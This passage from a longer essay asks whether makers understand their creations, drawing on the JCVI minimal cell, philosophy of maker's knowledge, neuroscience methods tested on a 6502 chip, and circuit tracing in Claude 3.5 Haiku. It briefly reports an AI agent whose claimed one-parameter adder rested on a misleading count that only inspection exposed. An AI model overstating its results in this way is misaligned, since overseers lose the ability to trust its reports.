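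The remaining answer is that nothing designed the inner algorithm. Its close fit to the task can still be explained without a designer, as the roundness of soap bubbles can. Wang and colleagues give much of the explanation. When one of the two numbers goes up by 1, every answer moves one place round the clock, and sine and cosine waves are the patterns that keep their frequency under such shifts. They show that if the parameters start small, this regularity in the training data makes each frequency grow almost independently of the others. So the arithmetic of remainders explains why the network uses waves, chance determines which frequencies dominate, and weight decay removes most of the others.

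The second and third answers are compatible if they apply to different things. The engineers used gradient descent to design the network, but no one designed the algorithm inside it. This seems better than calling gradient descent a designer, which adds little to the explanation once we know how the training worked. This view would be less convincing if the training process built explicit models of several possible networks, predicted how each would perform and chose among them, because such a process would pass stricter versions of the tests.

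It also means the people who trained the network had no special access to its algorithm. Knowing the training set-up helped them, but they found the circles by examining the finished parameters. Fuentes and colleagues, who did not help make the network, could download the same parameters and find something its makers had not reported.

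## A synthetic cell with unexplained genes and maker's knowledge

In 2016, biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) announced a bacterium whose entire genome they had designed on a computer and synthesised from chemicals, but they could not say exactly what nearly a third of its genes did. They had set out to understand life by building the simplest cell they could, an approach related to the common assumption that whoever makes a thing understands it best. Developers of trained neural networks are in a similar position, because they have every parameter of a network but can only partly interpret them.

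### Four designs for a minimal cell

Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, wanted a cell so simple that they could work out the function of every gene. They started from JCVI-syn1.0, a cell with a synthetic genome that the J. Craig Venter Institute had made in 2010. Its 901 genes were almost exact copies of the genes of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that parasitizes mammals.

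The team first tried to work out which genes a cell could do without, using published biochemistry and experiments with transposons. These are pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome and can disable the genes they land in. If cells survived with a gene disabled, the researchers counted it as nonessential. They left 440 such genes out of their design, divided the new genome into eight segments, and tested each one in a genome whose other seven segments came from syn1.0. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

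The experiments had misled the researchers because a cell can survive without a gene and still need it to grow well. They collected about 80,000 colonies, each descended from a cell with a single insertion, and checked which disabled genes were still present after more than 40 further generations. They classed 240 genes as essential because cells rarely survived with insertions there, and 432 as nonessential because cells with insertions there grew as well as the rest. They classed the remaining 229 as "quasi-essential" because cells could live without them at first but were later displaced by faster-growing cells.

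The second design kept the quasi-essential genes. Each new segment now worked alongside seven old ones, but a genome made of all eight new segments did not produce a living cell. Bacteria often have two genes for the same essential job. Either gene looks dispensable when researchers disable it alone, because the other still does the job. The team had deleted one gene of such a pair from one segment and the other from a different segment.

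In the third round, they identified 26 genes they might need to put back, and got a living cell after reusing part of one old segment. In the fourth, they removed about 40 more genes. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes and a smaller genome than any natural organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. Its population doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for syn1.0.

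The finished cell contains 111 genes that the first design left out and lacks 100 that it kept. Hutchison and colleagues concluded that they had not known enough to design a minimal genome from first principles. In the second round, cells with one of the new segments grew very slowly until chance mutations produced faster-growing ones. The team eventually discovered that they had deleted the DNA that switched on an essential gene, and that the mutations had compensated for the deletion.

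The researchers specified every letter of the final genome, so in that respect it is more like Tracr's compiled letter-counter than like Llama. But they copied the genes from a natural bacterium and chose which ones to keep largely through tests of survival and growth. They could therefore write the genome accurately, like Bonaventure's scribe, without being able to explain all of it.

### The genes that remain unexplained

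Of the 473 genes, 149 had no specific known function in 2016. For 84 of these, the team could name only a general type, such as a protein that carries something across the cell's membrane, without knowing what it carries. They could not name even a general type for the other 65. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, attribute these gaps partly to evolution, which builds new functions out of existing structures and so produces awkward, makeshift solutions. They recommend searching for the missing functions as an engineer would.

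Biologists have since explained many of these genes. According to JCVI, 92 of the 493 genes in JCVI-syn3A, a version with some genes added back, were still unexplained by the time of a 2022 simulation. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* explains that syn3.0 tended to form filaments and bubbles as it grew, and that a different design for one segment restored a regular shape.

In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) put the share of genes with unknown functions at about 15 percent in August 2026. They found informative similarities to known proteins for 16 of the 56 unexplained proteins they examined, but biologists still have to test the proposed functions in the laboratory. These counts use different versions of the cell and different standards for what counts as known, so they give only a rough idea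 of the rate of progress.

Several proteins resemble bacterial toxins, antitoxins or defences against viruses, which a cell living in a rich broth without parasites should not need. Some look like enzymes that have lost the parts needed to work. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that disabling some of these genes may harm the cell by disturbing a neighbouring gene, so the protein itself might not matter. Researchers can therefore know that disabling a gene kills the cell without knowing what the gene is for, or even whether its protein does anything useful.

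Researchers have simulated the cell despite these gaps. In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) modelled how syn3A balances the demands of metabolism, growth and processing genetic information. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated a whole cell cycle in three dimensions, including how the cell copies its chromosome and divides into two daughter cells. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the 105-minute cycle took six days to simulate. On average, the simulated cycle finished within two minutes of the real one. The model also matched measurements of the number of ribosomes (which make proteins) and of how long RNA messages last.

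The agreement is impressive, but it is not a pure prediction, because the researchers used measurements of real cells to build and refine the model. A simulation of this type also does not have to explain every gene. It can track how many copies of a protein the cell makes, and how much energy it uses to make them, without representing what the protein does.

### Why making was supposed to give knowledge

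In 1656 Thomas Hobbes wrote that geometers can prove their results because people draw the lines and figures themselves. Elsewhere he gave the example of a flat figure that looks like a circle. Nobody can tell by looking whether it is exactly circular, but if you know that someone drew it by fixing one end of a line and swinging the other end round, you can prove that every point on the edge is the same distance from the centre. Hobbes thought people could have the same kind of knowledge of politics, because they make the state. He thought they could work out only possible causes of natural effects, because they did not make natural bodies.

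In 1710, Giambattista Vico turned this into a general principle that the true (*verum*) and the made (*factum*) are interchangeable. He held that knowing a thing fully means grasping how its elements fit together, which only someone who put them together can do. On this view, God knows nature completely because he made it, and people know mathematics because they invented its points and lines. Vico allowed people a lesser knowledge in physics, where an experimenter can produce something similar to a natural effect.

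Both arguments depend on the maker having specified the structure. The person who draws the circle knows that its radius is constant because keeping it constant was part of the method. Tracr's letter-counter fits this pattern, since anyone with its source code can work out what each labelled number will hold. Llama's developers specified the architecture and the training procedure, so by Vico's standard they know those, but the procedures that training produced are, for them, more like Hobbes's natural bodies.

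Vico later made a bolder claim in the *New Science*, that people can understand the history of their own institutions because people made them, even though the results often differed from what anyone intended. On this view, unplanned products might still be intelligible to their makers because they come from human minds. That could give some hope of understanding language models, which learn from human writing. However, a network's methods need not resemble human ones. For example, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds two numbers by converting them to angles, which few people would do.

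In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe calls what people know of their own intentional actions practical knowledge. People normally have it without watching themselves, and it sets a standard for what happens instead of recording it, as a shopping list does. Suppose a man's list says "butter" but he picks up margarine. The list is fine, and he has bought the wrong thing. If a detective who is recording his purchases writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record.

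Radford and colleagues intended to remove non-English pages from GPT-2's training text, so the French pages that remained were a mistake. But they did not know from their intention that any remained, and they needed a language detector to find out, as anyone else would have.

Practical knowledge also depends on how one describes the action. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man knows he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank. Nanda and colleagues similarly knew they were training a network to add, but not that they were making one that places numbers on circles.

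When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard at Caltech bore the words "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Craig Venter's team encoded the remark in the DNA of syn1.0 but, according to The Scientist's *News in a nutshell*, misquoted it as "What I cannot build, I cannot understand."

In both versions, being able to make something is necessary for understanding it, but neither implies that people understand whatever they make. Feynman probably also meant working something out from scratch, which copying a bacterium's genes does not require. The failed first design tested this better than the successful fourth one because it relied more on what the biologists thought they understood.

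### Thomasson, Kornblith and the carabiner worker

Amie Thomasson defends a more limited advantage for makers. She thinks makers' concepts help determine what an artifact kind is, and so holds that some makers cannot be completely wrong about the kinds they make. The inventors of the carabiner, the metal clip climbers use to attach ropes, could hardly have discovered later that carabiners were a sort of cutlery. A whole community can, however, be badly wrong about a natural kind, as people were when they took whales for fish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomasson does not extend the makers' advantage to users, or even to everyone who helps make a thing, so workers on a production line may lack it.

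Hilary Kornblith doubts that makers have any special advantage. In Kornblith's example, a worker named Harry assembles carabiners without knowing what they are for. He may make good ones, but any climber knows more about what they are. Kornblith argues that people get the concept of an artifact from familiarity with it, and users can be as familiar with a thing as its makers. If people stop using a thing for its original purpose, the users' concept seems to matter more than the maker's. Familiarity is not always enough, since archaeologists can handle an object for years without learning its function.

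Thomasson can reply, as Juvshik does, that Harry is not the relevant maker. But then the maker's advantage depends on having the right concept, which a climber can have without making anything. The inventor still has some authority at the beginning, because before anyone has used a new kind of thing, nobody else can say what it is supposed to be.

Even if Thomasson is right, her argument concerns what kind of thing an artifact is, not how it works. OpenAI's researchers could speak with authority about what they were trying to make when they trained GPT-2, but not about whether it could translate French or which parts of the network it used to do so. A developer who says "we built it, so we know what it does" is claiming much more than Thomasson defends.

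### Where the black boxes are

The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel thinks no maker fully understands what they make. In his view, building anything requires "black boxes all the way down", because every builder relies on processes they did not design and do not understand. One of his main examples is ecological restoration, in which people repair damaged land so that it can develop beyond their plans. He thinks ordinary artifacts are "wild" in the same sense, since they always do things their makers did not intend.

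JCVI's methods support Vogel because the team relied on living cells it had not designed. It used yeast cells to join pieces of synthetic DNA into a complete genome, then transplanted the genome into a living cell of a related bacterium, whose existing machinery began to read it.

Other biologists have tried to rely less on existing cells. Cockerill (2026), in *For The First Time, Scientists Say They've Built a Synthetic Cell*, reports that a University of Minnesota team says it has built a synthetic cell entirely from scratch and watched it complete a life cycle, including reproduction. Saey (2026), in *No, the ‘first synthetic life’ isn’t alive*, describes these "SpudCells" as a step towards synthetic life. But even people who build cells from scratch depend on the chemistry of their ingredients.

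Even if every artifact contains black boxes, trained networks are unusual in where theirs are. A carpenter may not know why glue sets, but knows what each leg and joint does for the chair and can predict what will happen if one breaks. In a network, people completely understand the lowest level, which is ordinary arithmetic, and they can observe the behaviour. But they mostly don't know how the arithmetic produces the behaviour, and that intermediate level is the one a carpenter knows best.

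The minimal cell falls between designed artifacts and trained neural networks in how well its makers understand it. Biologists know its complete DNA sequence, can watch it grow, and can explain most of its genes. For the remaining genes, they lack an explanation connecting the sequence to the cell's growth, much as developers lack one connecting a network's weights to its behavior.

### What a network's makers know

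Developers know a network's training recipe, including its architecture, objective and training schedule, because they chose it. This is the best case for maker's knowledge in Anscombe's sense, and outsiders may never learn these details if a company keeps them secret. But developers know some parts of the recipe, such as the training text, only in outline. If four tokens make about three words, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need around 90,000 years to read Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens. Developers can also know a recipe without knowing why it works, as with the formula that Llama's layers use.

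A network's developers can look up any of its exact parameters because they have the file. Making the network gives them this knowledge only in that they have the file first. Anyone who downloads Llama has the same numbers, just as anyone can read a published genome without having synthesised it.

**Aggregate regularities.** Developers can often predict a network's loss before they train it. They train a series of smaller models and fit a curve, which commonly has the form

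loss = E + a / Cᵇ

where C is the amount of computing power, E is the level that the loss approaches, and a and b are numbers estimated from the smaller runs. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, end with losses of 3.70, 3.30 and 2.98, and that E is 1.70. The part of the loss above E is then 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, so it shrinks by a fifth each time. After two more tenfold increases it should be 1.28 × 0.8² = 0.82, giving a loss of about 2.52. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

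Developers get these curves by making many networks and comparing them. They learn from making the networks as they would from an experiment, so an outsider with the same results could fit the same curve. The prediction also leaves out a great deal. A loss of 2.52 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 8 percent, but nobody can infer from this whether the model can translate French. The breeder's equation has a similar limitation.

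Making a network does not give its makers knowledge of the mechanisms inside it, so researchers have to look for them afterwards by examining and altering the finished network. Makers have practical advantages in doing this. Nanda and colleagues could follow the growth of the addition circuit because they had saved copies of the network during training. Developers can also retrain a network with one thing changed, much as JCVI could synthesise a new genome in under three weeks and see whether it worked. An outsider with the same saved copies and enough computing power would have the same advantages.

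### Understanding as a skill

This list treats knowledge as something people either have or lack. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, focus instead on what people can do with it. They start from Henk de Regt's account of scientific understanding, in which scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. De Jong and De Haro extend this to technology, and define technological understanding as the ability to recognise how someone can use an artifact to achieve a practical aim. In design, it is the ability to devise an artifact whose physical structure produces a phenomenon that achieves the aim. Their examples include magnetic resonance imaging, which hospitals have used for decades, and quantum computers, still under development.

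By this standard, developers understand a good deal about training but much less about the trained network. They know without calculating that too high a learning rate can make the loss rise, and that adding French text to the training data will probably improve a model's French. An engineer can use a circuit diagram to predict roughly what would happen if a component changed, but for most parameters in a large language model, nobody can predict even the rough effect of a change without running the model.

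The JCVI team's understanding improved in the same practical sense. At first they badly misjudged which deletions a cell would survive. By the fourth design they were much better at predicting this, although they still could not explain 149 of the genes they kept. De Jong and De Haro's account has the advantage of counting this improvement as a real achievement, which Vico's principle would miss.

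It could also make developers sound as if they understand more than they do. A company that reliably trains useful models has achieved its aim, and might therefore claim to understand them. But de Jong and De Haro also expect people to anticipate how an artifact will work in different circumstances. Developers who know how to get good results on their tests may not be able to anticipate how a model will behave in situations they have not tested.

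### When AI models do some of the making

AI models now write much of the code at the companies that train them, and they do a growing share of the research. This mainly affects knowledge of the recipe, the kind of knowledge that engineers got most directly from making a model. When engineers choose a learning rate or a rule for filtering data, they know what it is because they decided it. If an AI agent chooses it, they have to read the code or the logs to find out, which puts them closer to the position of Anscombe's detective than to that of the shopper.

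The contest over small networks that add has already produced an example. Ganesan's agent seemed to have built an adder with one parameter. That count was misleading, but Ganesan could not have known this just from having set the task, and someone had to look at what the agent had done to find out.

This loss is easier to repair than ignorance of a network's mechanisms. People designed programming languages to be readable, and a company can require its agents to record what they change and why. Large projects also divided this knowledge among many people long before AI agents joined them. Probably no single engineer at Meta knew every detail of Llama's recipe, for example. But agents can produce changes faster than people can check them. An engineer who approves a thousand changes after reading only the summaries may know little more about the resulting recipe than Harry knows about climbing.

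An AI model that designs its successor would not automatically understand the successor's mechanisms either. If it uses gradient descent, it chooses a recipe and the training procedure sets the parameters, as when people train models. But it might be better than people at examining the result. Biologists studying the minimal cell already get this kind of help. Mushegian and colleagues used AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes, to help search for the functions of unexplained genes. Comparing protein sequences was enough for more than half of their proposals, but in some cases the comparison was inconclusive and the predicted shapes provided the clue.

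## Reverse engineering tested on a microprocessor

The makers of the minimal cell had its full genome sequence but still had to find out by experiment what many of its genes do. Biologists often do this by disabling a part and seeing what goes wrong, and people who study brains and neural networks use much the same method. Researchers can't easily tell how far to trust such methods when they have no known answer to check the results against. One way to test the methods is to use them on a machine that engineers already understand.

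### A broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik worried that biologists seemed to understand the processes they studied less as they collected more facts. His own field, the study of how cells kill themselves, was producing about 10,000 papers a year. Following a schoolteacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, he imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

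The biologists would first get funding for a large supply of identical working radios. They would sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios, and see which damage stopped the music. Someone would discover that the radio needs its aerial and name it the Most Important Component. A rival would find radios that work without the aerial but need a different part, and the two camps would argue until somebody noticed the switch that selects between the two parts. Eventually they would have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

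The catalogue would help if a part had burnt out, because a burnt part looks different. It would not help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, since tuning does not show in a part's appearance or connections. Lazebnik blamed the way biologists describe things. Their diagrams put a favourite protein in the middle and join it to everything else with arrows, which is too vague for calculation. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the value of each component, so an engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and work out what it will do. (The diagram for this radio was lost, which was partly why it was still broken.)

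Tuning is an even bigger problem in neural networks, where training usually changes only the numbers, not the connections. People already have those numbers, the kind of quantities Lazebnik wanted for cells, but they mostly can't recognize what part of a network does the way an engineer can recognize an amplifier in a circuit diagram.

### Donkey Kong on a simulated chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out the exercise in practice, on a more complex machine. They used the MOS 6502, the microprocessor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. An earlier team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the 3,510 transistors connect. That team built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and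 Kording used it to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games.

Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by changing the contents of small stores called registers. To add two numbers, the decoder switches on an arithmetic unit. This unit contains an eight-bit adder built from one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

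The first analysis used an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections. Applied to the wiring around three registers, it picked out transistors that store data, others that mostly invert a signal, and others that control the registers' access to a shared data line. These groups reflect real differences in how the transistors are connected, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal how the chip computes.

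Next they jammed each transistor on in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. About 1,565 made no difference. The transistors that stopped only one game belong to general parts, such as adders, which that game happens to need in order to start, so none of them is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. Someone who found a brain region necessary for just one behaviour might make the mistake of concluding that the region was for that behaviour.

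Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with something the animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching from off to on as a neuron firing, and plotted this switching against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness. None of the five they showed had any direct role in setting the brightness, and the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

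In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, but a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together. Neuroscientists see the same combination in real neurons and often hope it will reveal how the neurons interact.

Another method, Granger causality, tests whether adding one signal's past to another's improves predictions of the second signal. It correctly detected, from average activity in five areas of the chip, that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

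The most successful method was dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few patterns. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared them with 25 known signals. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are important parts of the design, but the researchers recognised them only because they had the list of signals. Knowing that the chip has a clock also does not explain how it adds numbers.

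The simulation has no noise, so anyone who repeated the experiment with jammed transistors would get the same counts. The methods produced reliable facts, but together these facts did not explain how the chip is organised, and more recordings of the same kind would not have helped.

### Better experiments and better analysis

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is very different from a chip. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and can sometimes take over from damaged neighbours. Most of these differences should make a brain harder to understand, so a method's failure on the chip still counts against it. A more worrying difference is that the chip has a neat hierarchy, while the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has one. If the brain doesn't, a method that is bad at finding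 hierarchies might still be useful for studying it, but a full explanation of the brain would be much harder to define.

Critics also thought that games were a poor test. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) argues that the chip is a general-purpose computer, so experimenters should look for damage to its general computing functions. This seems right, and Jonas and Kording make a similar point. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, removing transistors would have been much more informative. But experimenters have to suspect that the chip does arithmetic before they can design that experiment. Jonas and Kording say that knowing it contained adders would have let them search for adders. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concludes that they had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

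Better analysis can extract more information from the same recordings. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, disturbed the transistors one at a time and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of the simulation, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causally linked. They then tested whether methods that only observe the chip could identify linked pairs. They measured average precision, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.008 (300/36,000) for random guessing. On Donkey Kong, four standard methods averaged between 0.08 and 0.13. A transformer trained on known links among half of the transistors scored 0.48 on the other half, and did about as well on the two games it had not trained on.

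This is a large improvement, but the transformer learned from many known answers, which nobody has for a brain. It also identifies only which transistors affect which others, so someone would still have to work out that a group of them forms an adder.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied the practice of removing one part at a time. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Silencing one neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did little harm. Yet cutting only the connection from that neuron back to itself did more damage than any other single cut.

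The neuron's output meant "do nothing". Another neuron excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. When the researchers cut the self-connection, the neuron's output overrode the others and the player froze. When they also cut the exciting connection, the network played normally again.

To measure what each part contributes, Fakhar and Hilgetag removed many combinations of parts and averaged the difference each part made. This average is the part's Shapley value. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that the network scores 300 when intact, 150 without the brake, and 300 whenever the exciting connection is missing. The brake adds 150 points when the exciting connection is present and none when it is missing, so its value is 75. The exciting connection makes no difference when the brake is present and lowers the score by 150 points when it is missing, so its value is −75. Cutting only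 the exciting connection would have suggested that it did nothing. The Shapley values still do not explain what the connections do, and the researchers had to trace the network's activity to find that out.

### Working backwards from a finished system

Engineers who take apart a competitor's product and biologists who study a cell are both doing reverse engineering. They have a working system but no design document, and they try to figure out how the system works. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) divides the job into analysing what the system does and dissecting it into physical parts. In practice people alternate between guessing what a part is for and changing it to test the guess.

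The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology* (2017) describes a case where this succeeded. Biologists noticed that a few small circuits occur more often than expected by chance in the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*. In one of them, gene X activates gene Z both directly and through a third gene, Y. If Z needs both signals, a brief burst of X should not activate it, because Y will not have time to build up. Mathematical analysis suggested that the circuit filters out such bursts, and experiments in living bacteria confirmed it. The experimenters used a guess about the circuit's function to decide what to vary, whereas Jonas and Kording jammed every transistor without such a guess.

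Daniel Dennett considers guesses about purpose central to reverse engineering. Engineers who find unusually heavy wires in a rival's product assume that the rival had a reason for paying for them, and look for it. Dennett thinks biologists can reason the same way about the products of natural selection. But in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), he also warned that human engineers try to keep the parts of a system from interfering with one another, while evolution has no foresight and can use a side effect that happens to help. Thompson's unconnected cells are a good example, because anyone who assumed that a person had designed the circuit would probably have ignored them.

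The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementational level is the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It can add the digits from right to left and carry, using either metal wheels or electronics. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the problem is addition modulo 113, the procedure uses angles, and the weights implement it. Most of what Jonas and Kording learned about the chip was at the implementational level.

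Facts about one level do not settle the others, because different mechanisms can do the same job and one mechanism can contribute to several jobs. Green (2015) discusses this problem in *Can biological complexity be reverse engineered?* and adds that the relation between mechanisms and abilities can change over time. Something similar happens even in the chip, where Wang and Kording found one transistor that affected many others at one moment and hardly any at another. The biologists Erez Braun and Shimon Marom had argued that such complexity makes it hopeless to reverse engineer living things. Green disagrees because reverse engineers can study changing systems as wholes, without explaining everything part by part. Boudry and Pigliucci (2013) are more pessimistic about working back from an organism's traits to its genetic instructions, which they think is probably intractable except in the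 simplest cases.

### Features without purposes

Looking for the purpose of every feature can also mislead, because some features have none. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this objection in 1979, using St Mark's Basilica in Venice as their example. Its domes rest on arches, and between the arches are tapering triangular spaces that Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. The mosaics there fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for them, but they argued that the spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches. They accused many biologists of dividing organisms into traits, inventing an advantage for each, and inventing another when the first explanation failed. Dennett replied that the builders could have filled those corners in other ways and may have chosen this one partly for the mosaics. Even if he is right about Venice, some features of organisms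 are surely by-products.

When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity within different regions of the chip, they found rhythms that looked rather like brain waves. Neuroscientists have suggested that such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but the chip's rhythms are just a side effect of its computing. Many of the 1,565 transistors that had no effect in the experiment probably matter in other programs, since starting three games uses only some of the chip's abilities.

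Sara Green, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that reverse engineering in biology does not depend on adaptationism, the view that natural selection shaped every trait for its job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think systems biologists typically use a "thin" notion of design, which concerns only how a system's structure relates to what it can do. The circuit in *E. coli* filters out brief signals whether selection favoured it for doing so or it arose by accident.

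This thin notion suits trained networks because researchers can find out what a part does without deciding whether gradient descent is a designer. It also allows for unused leftovers, such as the sixth frequency that the modular addition network picks up but never uses. However, researchers can't tell from what a part does alone what it is supposed to do, so they can't tell whether it has malfunctioned.

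### Systems with known answers

Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists test their methods on well-understood machines before relying on them to study brains. Some researchers have taken this up, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the simulated chip among the datasets for testing methods for finding causes. People who study neural networks have good reason to do the same, because they use many of the same methods. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common way of reading information from a model's layers is essentially equivalent to a method for analysing brain scans. Networks that Tracr compiles from a program could serve the same purpose as the chip, since anyone can compare a method's results with the source code.

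Such tests are better for exposing bad methods than for proving that a method is good. The 6502 and Tracr's networks both have separate parts, which a trained network may lack, so a method could recover a compiled program perfectly and still fail on a trained network. To check a method on a network with no source code, researchers have to predict the effect of a change and then make the change.

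## Tracing the internal steps of a language model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published diagrams of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, reached particular answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares studying language models to studying organisms, because training and evolution are both simple processes that produce intricate results. The researchers tested their diagrams by altering the model's internal activity and checking whether its answers changed as the diagrams implied.

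### A readable stand-in

Many neurons in language models seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as the parts of such a diagram. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used features instead, which they obtained by training a second network to imitate part of the language model.

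Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, takes over from the neurons, which do the work that follows the attention step in each layer. It reads the numbers entering a layer, switches on a few features, and uses them to reconstruct what the neurons in that layer and later ones would have produced. Gradient descent trains it to minimise

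reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The error is the squared difference between the neurons' output and the reconstruction. Each feature's penalty rises with its activity but levels off, so the total works roughly like a count of active features. The researchers choose λ, and a higher value leaves fewer features to interpret but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which typically only about a hundred were active at any one token. Nobody wrote these features. The researchers labeled a feature, for example "Texas", after looking at passages in which it was active.

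Swapping the neurons for the transcoder gives a replacement model. On a small 18-layer model that the team used for testing, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence. To study a single prompt, the team adds the replacement's errors back in and copies the original's attention patterns. The output then matches exactly, but the two models may still reach it in different ways.

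An attribution graph is a diagram of this calculation for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The number on each arrow is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the strength of its connection to the feature at its end. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 1.2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.5 and an error contributes −0.2, the total is 1.5. If the "Texas" feature switches on above 1, it is active only because of "Dallas", since the other contributions add up to 0.3.

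Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program keeps the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". To test this path, they suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku itself and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The researchers had labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. Holding parts of the model fixed during such an experiment guarantees some agreement with the graph, so they gave most weight to changes in the model's answers.

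The same graph had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", as if the model had partly memorised the answer. This fits the argument in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one model can combine crude and sophisticated mechanisms. The paper therefore recommends asking which mechanisms carry out a given task rather than ranking language models as a class.

### Adding 36 and 59

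Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Haiku combines the estimate and the last digit to get 95.

The last-digit path has to go through an intermediate step, for a reason that applies to any network of this type. A feature adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Let f(a, b) be the total a feature receives when the numbers are a and b. If each number contributes separately, then

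f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds up a weight for each digit and responds when the total passes a threshold. To detect sums of 5, it would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also respond to at least one of these wrong pairs. A person writing the weights by hand would face the same restriction. Haiku gets around it with features that each respond to a particular pair of final digits, like entries in an addition table. Later features combine the pairs that give the same result.

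Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments therefore support the division into two paths better than they support any exact account of what happens when one path fails.

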